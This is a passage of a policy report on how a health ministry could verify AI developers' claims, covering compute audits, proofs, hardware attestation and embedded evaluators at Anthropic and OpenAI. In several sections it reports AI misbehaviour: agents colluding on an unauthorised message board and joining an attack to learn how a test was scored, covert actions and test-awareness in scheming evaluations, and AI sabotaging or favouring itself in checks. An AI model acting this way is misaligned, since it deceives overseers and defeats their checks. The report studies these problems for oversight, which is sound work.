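Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared computing as a separate problem. One approach is to add up the work that auditors have verified and compare it with what the developer's chips could have done. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the auditors can account for 68 million. The missing 4 million could run about 5,500 chips in secret all month. A developer might still hide work even if every chip-hour is accounted for. Scher and Thiergart explain that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10 units of work may use 15. A developer could claim to have repeated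 more than it did and use the difference for something else.

A developer could also have computers that the auditors don't know about. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use, and they doubt that power use would reveal a data centre of that size. They are writing about states, though, and a company would probably find it harder to hide its purchases from its suppliers and accountants.

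Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance with rules on AI. Three rely on technology: security features in AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. They think states could probably get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress, but that the methods based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. For example, an engineer who knows about a secret training run can report it even if no log records it.

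All this work is about projects that use thousands of chips for months. Fine-tuning a model on one ministry's records could take far less computing power, so it might not show up in any account of how much a large developer uses.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Ana learned that her two balls were different colours, but not which one was red. This was a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that a claim is true. A developer could use one to show that a secret model had produced a particular answer. It would publish a commitment to the weights of the model that passed its tests. When a clinic asked a question, the developer would send the answer with a proof that those weights produced it from that question. The clinic could check the proof without seeing the weights.

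Proofs of this kind are quick to check but very slow to produce. Lim and Yong's method gives an idea of the time and hardware needed, although it is not zero-knowledge, because its proofs might leak information about the weights. They divided one run of Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, into 163 parts and proved five of them. Producing the proof took 21 minutes on a machine with 2 terabytes of memory, and checking it took 46 seconds. Two of the five parts handle the question and the answer. The method chose the other three at random from the remaining 161, so it had only a 1.9% chance of catching a single false part among those 161. If the same fault recurred in every run, it would take 160 independent audits to have a 95% chance of catching it.

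The proof also applies to a version of the model that uses rounded numbers. In tests, such a version picked the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original about 85% of the time. A commitment identifies a set of weights, not a product name, so someone still has to confirm that the evaluators tested those weights.

Proving how a developer trained a model is harder still. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that an earlier method, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 104 days. *zkLLMPoT* avoids this by proving facts about the finished model. That could support a claim about what the model can do, but it wouldn't show which data the developer trained it on. As of late 2026, zero-knowledge proofs about large language models are still research prototypes.

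### Hardware attestation

A chip can provide similar evidence using far fewer resources, as long as the ministry trusts the chip's manufacturer. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When a program starts, the chip hashes the software it has loaded, and the model's weights if required, and signs the hash with its key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, then compare the hash with that of the software they expected.

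Scher and Thiergart explain how this could show that a company is using the same model that evaluators tested. The chip signs a hash during the evaluation and another when the model serves customers, and an inspector compares the two. Chips with this feature usually also have a "trusted execution environment", a protected area meant to keep data secret even from the machine's owner. The industry sells the combination as confidential computing.

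In 2024, according to Scher and Thiergart, this worked on only one Nvidia H100 chip at a time, while large models need several. Nvidia had not designed it to withstand advanced physical attacks, and the chips had not been tested enough to be sure they were secure. By April 2026, Harack considered the technology probably good enough for commercial models, though not for state secrets that the United States or China might try hard to steal. He describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. The three organisations inspected one another's code, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data. He thinks they could already use the method at scale.

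The main difficulty is therefore adopting it. A developer has to run its service on suitable chips and let an outsider inspect the software, and the ministry needs someone who can understand that software. A genuine signature on a program that secretly copies patient records would only prove that the chip was running that program, and would not show what the developer's other machines were doing.

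### Help from other AI systems

A ministry with few technical staff might use an AI system to read the logs and the software. Zhang and colleagues report mixed results from experiments in which a second AI model questioned the first in place of a human. With some pairs of models, the answers that didn't change under questioning were more accurate than the rest, but with other pairs they weren't. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which also tested this arrangement, reports strong results in chemistry and physics, where the questioning model was competent enough in the subject to keep challenging the other. A checker with too little expertise would have much the same difficulty as the ministry.

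A rival developer's model may know enough to check a developer's claim, and the rival has a reason to look for faults. Researchers have studied a formal version of this called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes the systems are equally capable and one of them is truthful. A rival's model may be less capable than the one it criticises, and the rival has a reason to exaggerate. A dishonest system can also build an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. And if both developers trained their models on similar material, the models may overlook the same mistake.

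The ministry can avoid some of these problems by acting only on findings that it can confirm by simpler means. If the rival's model flags segment 4,117 as false, an auditor can check by repeating that segment, whatever the rival's motives, just as a computer can check a mathematical proof no matter who wrote it. But if the model flags nothing, the auditor has nothing to confirm, so the ministry could plant 20 errors in a copy of the log to see how many the model finds.

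Planted errors are a poor test of a tool that comes from the developer under examination, because the tool could find all 20 and still ignore the one thing the developer wants to hide. This could happen even if the developer had no plan to deceive. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges favour their own answers, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a misaligned AI system might sabotage a check if that served its own aims. If the tool runs on the developer's servers, the developer can also see what the ministry is looking for. Harack points out that a developer that knows the tests in advance can build something that passes them while defeating their purpose.

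Scher and Thiergart suggest that states could jointly build an "evaluations bot" that examines secret systems and reports only its conclusions. In 2024 they thought this might take one to four years, and they cautioned that models capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy.

### The promise about patient data

The promise "We will not train on your patients' data" covers every computer the developer uses, for as long as a copy of the data exists. None of the four tools can directly establish that the developer is keeping this promise, but they can establish narrower facts that make it harder to break.

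The developer could seal the training data of each new model and let an auditor search it for the ministry's records. Searching text takes much less computing power than repeating the training, so the auditor could search all of the data instead of relying on a sample. The auditor would still have to repeat some of the training to confirm that the developer had used this data and no other, and the search would miss any model that the developer never declared. The ministry could also add some invented patients to its records and test whether later models can reproduce their details. If a model did, that would be strong evidence of a breach, but a failure to do so would be only weak evidence that the developer had kept its promise, because models can't reproduce most of their training data.

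Hardware attestation looks more promising because it could prevent the developer from getting a readable copy. The clinics' software would encrypt each record so that only a chip running an approved program could read it. The program would answer the question and delete the record. The software would first check the chip's signature and send nothing if the hash of the program had changed. The ministry would have to examine one program instead of everything the developer does. The developer could also offer its best model and still keep the weights secret, which it couldn't do if the model ran on the ministry's own computers.

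The ministry would need an expert to read the program and every update to it, and would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The developer would have to agree, and a customer that pays a nominal price has little power to insist. The developer may object that it has to look at conversations to catch misuse, although the approved program could include a filter for that.

Even if all these tools worked, they would provide evidence only about records and computation, not about the developer's intentions. A developer that planned to demand the whole archive as a condition of renewal would pass every check until it made the demand. The clinics' software could refuse to send records to a new program, but the ministry could maintain that refusal only if its clinics could manage without the model.

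## What do outside evaluators see, and what have they established?

The ministry can't send experts into a developer's offices, but it can read what outside evaluators publish after visiting. The value of their findings depends on how much access they had. An evaluator who queried a finished model for three days knows far less than one who spent three months with the company's records and staff, though both may call their work an independent assessment.

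### From questions to weights

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about the model, and time.

Evaluators who get no access before release can test only the public product. The developer's filters may hide what the model can do, and usage limits may stop the evaluators from running enough tests to get reliable results. Anything they find comes too late to affect the release.

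Black-box access before release solves some of these problems. The developer can switch off the filters, or supply a version it hasn't trained to refuse, so evaluators can see what the model might do for someone who got around the safeguards. The developer may also let them read the model's written reasoning, which helps show whether a model that failed a task was incapable or only unwilling.

Grey-box access adds some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. If a model has a 2% chance of giving a particular dangerous answer to a question, an evaluator who asks the question 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing that answer. With access to the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely the answer is. White-box access is full access, including the freedom to train the model further, so evaluators can test whether a little extra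 training brings out an ability the model had not shown.

Evaluators can look for what the developer missed if they know how it trained the model, which tests it ran and how the safeguards work. They also need time to design tests for each model and repeat any that go wrong. Some get more than 20 working days, but Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

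Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they think might be enough for a minor update to an existing model. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for models significantly more capable than the last. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for the largest jumps in ability or when the decision to release depends on the result. The levels are an attempt to fill a gap in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice.

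Deeper access also carries more risk for the developer. An evaluator with grey-box access might be able to work out a model's size and design from its probabilities, and a dishonest one could use an unfiltered model to plan a cyberattack. Thieves also target evaluators. In August 2026 METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen its key to some public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks as other industries do, for example with temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms.

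### What each grade can support

Evaluators who get a model to break into a well-protected test network have shown that it can do so, even if they had only black-box access. A failure to find danger is harder to interpret, because the model may have an ability that the evaluators did not bring out. Deeper access therefore matters most for findings that a model lacks a dangerous ability. It can also prevent false alarms, since evaluators with little time may overestimate a danger that a second round of tests would have ruled out.

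Even white-box access to a model leaves a lot to trust. The developer might sell customers a different version, or ignore the evaluators' findings when it decides whether to release the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore grade audits by how far their conclusions depend on believing the company. (Miles Brundage also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims.) They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

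- At AAL-1, the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one particular system.
- At AAL-2, they see more unpublished information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole.
- At AAL-3, they take still less for granted.
- At AAL-4, they can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything important.

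Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers near the front of the field, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Their contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that assess AI developers and would gain from more demand for audits. This makes their judgement about the upper levels more credible, because they were admitting that nobody in their profession could yet rule out deception by a developer.

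The claims in this table are illustrations of what evaluators could reasonably say with each kind of access.

| What the evaluators get | A claim they could support | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The product on sale | "The product refused these requests this week" | Filters may hide what the model can do |
| AL1 | "We asked the model to do this in many ways, and it failed" | Better questions might have succeeded |
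| AL2 | "We found little sign of this ability in the model's answers or probabilities" | Further training might bring it out |
| AL3 | "The model could not do this even after extra training" | Customers may be using a different version |
| Staff and company records as well | "The company followed its safety procedure before release" | Someone may have withheld or altered records |

The ministry's promise about patient data belongs in the last row, because evaluators can learn little about what the company does with its customers' records from even thorough testing of the model.

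### The negotiations over publication

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence", and Altman promised them "employee-like access".

Reuters reported in October that both companies were privately seeking significant control over what the evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

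Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. These replies are compatible with much of what Reuters reported, because a company can decide which parts of a report are confidential without having approval over the full text. Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

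More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in which evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR added its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

### Two embedded programmes

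Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish, so Anthropic's promise not to veto findings does not cover them. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing what Anthropic's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still redact passages. METR is the only evaluator in the third tier, where access is close to an employee's.

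Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Unlike bank inspectors, who have legal powers, METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, each with its own task. Apollo Research is to examine four claims about "subversion", meaning that a model covertly works against its developer:

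- OpenAI's training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), including failures that OpenAI's tests missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce is to look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which specialises in analysing the inner workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

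Apollo has described its terms in some detail, so they are the easiest to set beside METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Team | Six people, with company laptops and office space | Six people for four months |
| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can use | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
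| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff on an approved list; Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking to others |
| Power to block findings | None | OpenAI can't ask for a cut just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories; METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |
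| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Internal Slack messages |

OpenAI can also withhold other material for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, according to *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* on the Russian website the-geek.ru.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the system's logs. If it didn't have those logs, it could ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so publicly and explain how this limited its conclusions.

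The rule protects OpenAI against an employee's mistakes. An attestation is also more useful to the public than a casual remark, because the company has to answer for it. But when OpenAI declines, readers will probably find the refusal as hard to interpret as a redaction.

Neither programme would help the ministry much with its main worry. Anthropic doesn't let METR see customer data, so METR might not be able to trace what happened to a clinic's records. However, UA.News lists customer data among the things Anthropic can remove from METR's reports, so METR may see some of it. Apollo will see some of OpenAI's training data, but it will be looking for anything that rewards subversion.

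### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's terms

Critics argue that OpenAI's terms fall far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She values interviews because staff can tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing. She also objected that none of the organisations can read the Slack messages in which employees discuss their work (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

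The approved list makes this harder. An employee who isn't on it can approach Apollo to report a problem, but Apollo has to tell OpenAI before the employee and Apollo can discuss anything of substance, so someone who feared for their job would probably keep quiet.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

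By November, OpenAI had at least three public models to follow for an embedded evaluation: the evaluators' letter, METR's proposals and Anthropic's terms. Nobody has settled how such an evaluation should work, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its own chief executive had described. "Employee-like access" never meant unlimited access, since few employees of a large company can see everything, but employees can normally talk to one another without asking permission.

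OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord, which required independent assessment without specifying how it should work. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well have met that commitment but has not kept Altman's pledge. He still welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and their questions are worth asking, and he hopes it will lead to the access Altman described. For now, the ministry should count the pledge as unfulfilled and treat the programme as evidence of what OpenAI will agree to in writing.

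### What the Hugging Face inquiry added

METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved during the July attack on Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than steal the answers.

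Given these findings, a company could promise to keep its agents isolated from one another and sincerely believe it was doing so when it was not. A customer who tested the finished product would never learn of the failure. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, so the public did not depend on the outside evaluators alone.

The inquiry also shows how much the outsiders relied on OpenAI. The investigators had planned to spend two days there but spent six over three visits, Reuters reported, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They could ask only for material they had noticed was missing, and a set of transcripts with no visible gaps could still have been incomplete.

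OpenAI redacted unpublished information from the investigators' report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually provided. They acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Readers can therefore rely more on the report's conclusions than on its tone.

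METR staff have also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and found new weaknesses in both.

### METR's review of automated research

On 5 November METR published a review of what Anthropic's August risk report said about automated research. The same day, it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up that research, based on 11 weeks of examining internal data. Together they are an unusually direct outside check on a developer's public statements.

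Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" in August, but with less confidence than before because its best tests had become too easy for its models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said it had not reached this threshold, and that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2".

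METR estimated that progress in October 2026 was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence includes Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. Since October 2025, that score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

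METR's estimate of the speed of progress could include models the public had never seen. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz explains that these models raised the estimate to 1.9, from roughly 1.7 in one of Anthropic's system cards. The difference is fairly small, so an outsider could have come close to METR's figure using what Anthropic had already published. METR's access was more useful for finding out why progress had sped up and whether it would continue.

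METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the effects of the different causes simply add up, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, instead of twice as fast.

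Employees' own estimates were much higher. On average, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR warned that such answers are hard to interpret, and some of them came from informal polls on Slack. The estimates don't necessarily contradict the other figures, though. If 55% of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest went no faster, the whole project would take half as long.

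METR found no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. This is a good reason to think its access mattered, since an evaluator with only the first batch of data would have published a different answer.

#### Where Anthropic and METR agreed

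McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it was hard to say exactly how much, so he did not endorse the 80% figure. METR also concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe.

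They differed over how close Anthropic was to its threshold. Anthropic said the speedup was less than a factor of 2. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. Anthropic's statement was true by that calculation, but a reader might easily have imagined a comfortable margin. In the previous risk report, Anthropic's summary of its employee survey had been misleading in a similar way.

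METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values on both sides of the threshold, so its estimate did not prove that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic's August report had rejected that conclusion, but within a few months the company said in a public filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models. It added that it was evaluating the implications. The filing doesn't show that METR's review changed Anthropic's mind, since faster progress might have led it to the same conclusion.

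#### Objections to METR's estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the test scores fit a smaller speedup. Claude Mythos, one of the models in the data, came from a much larger training run, which would normally produce a one-off jump in ability. If METR allowed for this, he says, the scores would show progress only about 1.4 times as fast, well short of the threshold. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had not redacted.

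Shlegeris may be right, but the public can't check his reply because the evidence that would settle the matter is secret. METR had less freedom in this work than in the embedded programme, which Anthropic set up separately. Anthropic could redact any unpublished information. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions, what access METR had received, and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

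Some sceptics also point out that Anthropic's speedup looks smaller when they compare its models with competitors' models. METR thinks Anthropic may have been partly catching up, or that its models may have been less closely tuned to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined this question with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but the analysis convinced him of it.

In a text that uncutnews.ch reprinted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR lists several ways its estimate could be too high. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, or to the possibility that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 had been unusually slow. The tests also mostly cover tasks whose answers are easy to check, so other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently,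 and scores had sometimes understated the practical effects of new models.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that the researchers also disagreed among themselves. It adds that METR takes no payment for its evaluations but receives access to models and free use of them. Mowshowitz reports that the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for, but it can't show that they interpreted the hidden evidence correctly.

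### Tests, everyday use and the next model

Deeper access does not stop a model from behaving better when it detects a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research tested models for "covert actions", which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. Extra training reduced the rate from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges that the models' awareness of the tests may have distorted the results, so the researchers could not be sure how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary work.

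Even a rate of 0.4% can matter if people use a model often enough, since a million similar tasks would produce about 4,000 covert actions. The researchers designed their tasks to tempt the models, so the rate in the ministry's clinics might be far lower, though it might be higher for some task nobody thought to test. None of the tasks OpenAI announced for its four assessors concerns the quality of medical advice, so the ministry would still need to test the model on its own patients' languages, illnesses and medicines.

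An assessment can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Anthropic finished training two of its three unreleased models at about the time of METR's 11-week assessment. Apollo's work at OpenAI is due to last four months, and Anthropic finished training all three models in a similar period.

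Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of those conditions changes. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, with automated checks of things that change often. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a further review.

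The ministry could put the same idea into its contract by requiring the developer to name the version the evaluators tested and to tell the ministry before replacing it. The contract could also let the clinics keep using the old version until someone had assessed the new one. Hardware attestation could confirm which version was running. The developer might refuse to maintain an old model for one small customer, and the ministry would then have to decide how long to rely on an assessment of a model its clinics no longer used.

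## Can an evaluator chosen and paid by the developer be trusted?

An evaluator with excellent access may still have reasons to judge the developer leniently. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts worry about independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. A ministry reading an assessment would want to know who picked the evaluators, who paid them, and what they would have lost by giving a harsher verdict.

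### Dependence without fraud

A developer can end up with lenient reviews even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose there are 100 strict evaluators, who report a serious problem in 60% of their reviews, and 100 lenient ones, who do so in 20%. The two groups differ only in how much evidence they require before reporting a problem. If developers never rehire an evaluator that has reported a serious problem, about six strict evaluators and 51 lenient ones will still have work after three rounds, so almost nine in ten of those left will be lenient. This can happen without developers seeking lenient reviews, since they may just find some evaluators easier to work with.

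The prospect of future business gives an evaluator reason to please the developer, just as it gives the developer reason to treat the ministry well. An evaluator that earns $2 million a year from a client, and values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, would lose future income worth $18 million today if that client left for good. The public would benefit most from a strict report but isn't paying for it. A lenient report could damage the evaluator's reputation if something went wrong later, but outsiders often can't tell leniency from a reasonable judgement that turned out badly.

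Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe some less obvious ties. An assessor who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it that they cannot yet sell. Another may hope to work there in the future. Koivula and Tlaie say that such ties can weaken scrutiny without outright fraud, and that research on financial auditing finds that they bias results in management's favour. Their example of a severe failure is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud.

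### Accenture at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to expose their flaws, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

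Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies were already in business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, which would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic no se fía de su propia IA* (El Financiero, 2026) adds that Accenture launched a security product based on Claude in March and expected its work with AI partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir to more than double in the following year.

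This other business probably matters more than the evaluation fee. An alarming report from Faculty could make it harder for the rest of Accenture to sell services built on Claude, even if a government paid for the report. NPR found that neither company's press release acknowledged the potential conflict of interest. Andersen similarly stood to lose its consulting work as well as its audit.

There are also reasons to expect some rigour from Accenture. It has many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic, while a small evaluator that lost its main client might have to close. Accenture also installs Claude in its clients' systems and could be blamed if the model failed there, so it has a reason to look for serious faults. But it could report them to Anthropic privately, which would do little for a ministry that relies on published findings.

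The planned investment gives Accenture another interest to weigh, because it will presumably want a return on its $1 billion and the obvious customers for embedded evaluation are AI developers. Its agreement with Anthropic isn't exclusive, so it can do the same work for other developers. One likely customer is OpenAI, with which Accenture announced a similar commercial partnership days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). A reputation for harsh reports could drive these customers away, though it could also attract business if governments and large customers started to ignore reports from lenient evaluators. So far there is little sign that they distinguish lenient evaluators from harsh ones.

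### The open letter

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed the public letter in which evaluators asked for control of their findings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions for independence: AI developers should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on what it finds.

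Accenture meets the first condition but not the second. It may meet the third, since there is no sign that its fee depends on its findings, but a developer can still punish a finding by declining to renew the contract. These conditions don't stop a developer from choosing its evaluator or paying it a fixed fee. The evaluators behind the letter stood to gain from the second condition, which would rule out many of the large consultancies that might compete with them. That is a reason to look closely at the condition, but the Enron case suggests it is sensible.

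Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets this standard depends on how much business counts as dependence. Anthropic is probably a small part of Accenture's income, but Accenture has tens of thousands of staff trained to use Claude, so falling out with Anthropic would be inconvenient.

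Anthropic agrees that direct payment is not ideal. It said it was paying Accenture itself because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the company proposed this in a policy framework in June. For now, Anthropic plans to use different evaluators under different funding arrangements, and the main alternative so far is METR.

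### An evaluator that refuses payment

METR relies on donations. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has never accepted money from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones.

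This removes the threat of a lost fee and means METR has no consulting business to protect. If Anthropic disliked a report and stopped working with METR, METR's staff would still get their salaries.

METR still needs the developers' permission for much of its work, such as its report on the agents inside four companies. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR tells donors that their support makes such research possible, but their money could not have replaced access if the companies had refused it. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of developers' products give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

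An unpaid evaluator may still lack full editorial freedom. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR had to approve the final text.

Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic for other reasons. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The ban on employees' donations deals with only one such tie. It can't do much about friendships, or about views of AI that people share because they have spent years in the same circles. Donors can be biased too, since people who give money to prevent an AI catastrophe may be more interested in alarming findings than in reassuring ones. A ministry that fears a whitewash may not mind that bias,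 but it could miss out on a useful model if an evaluator exaggerated the danger.

METR's small size may be the hardest problem to fix. It lists about 25 technical staff on its website, and it has six people embedded at Anthropic and also works inside OpenAI. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that METR must compete directly with the AI companies for staff to follow their increasingly complicated safety arguments. Koivula and Tlaie think philanthropy is too small and unpredictable to support a whole profession of assessors. METR could not evaluate every developer's models at this depth, let alone the version of a model that a particular country's clinics use.

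### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on changing how auditors are paid comes from Gujarat, in western India. The state required certain polluting plants to commission regular audits of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

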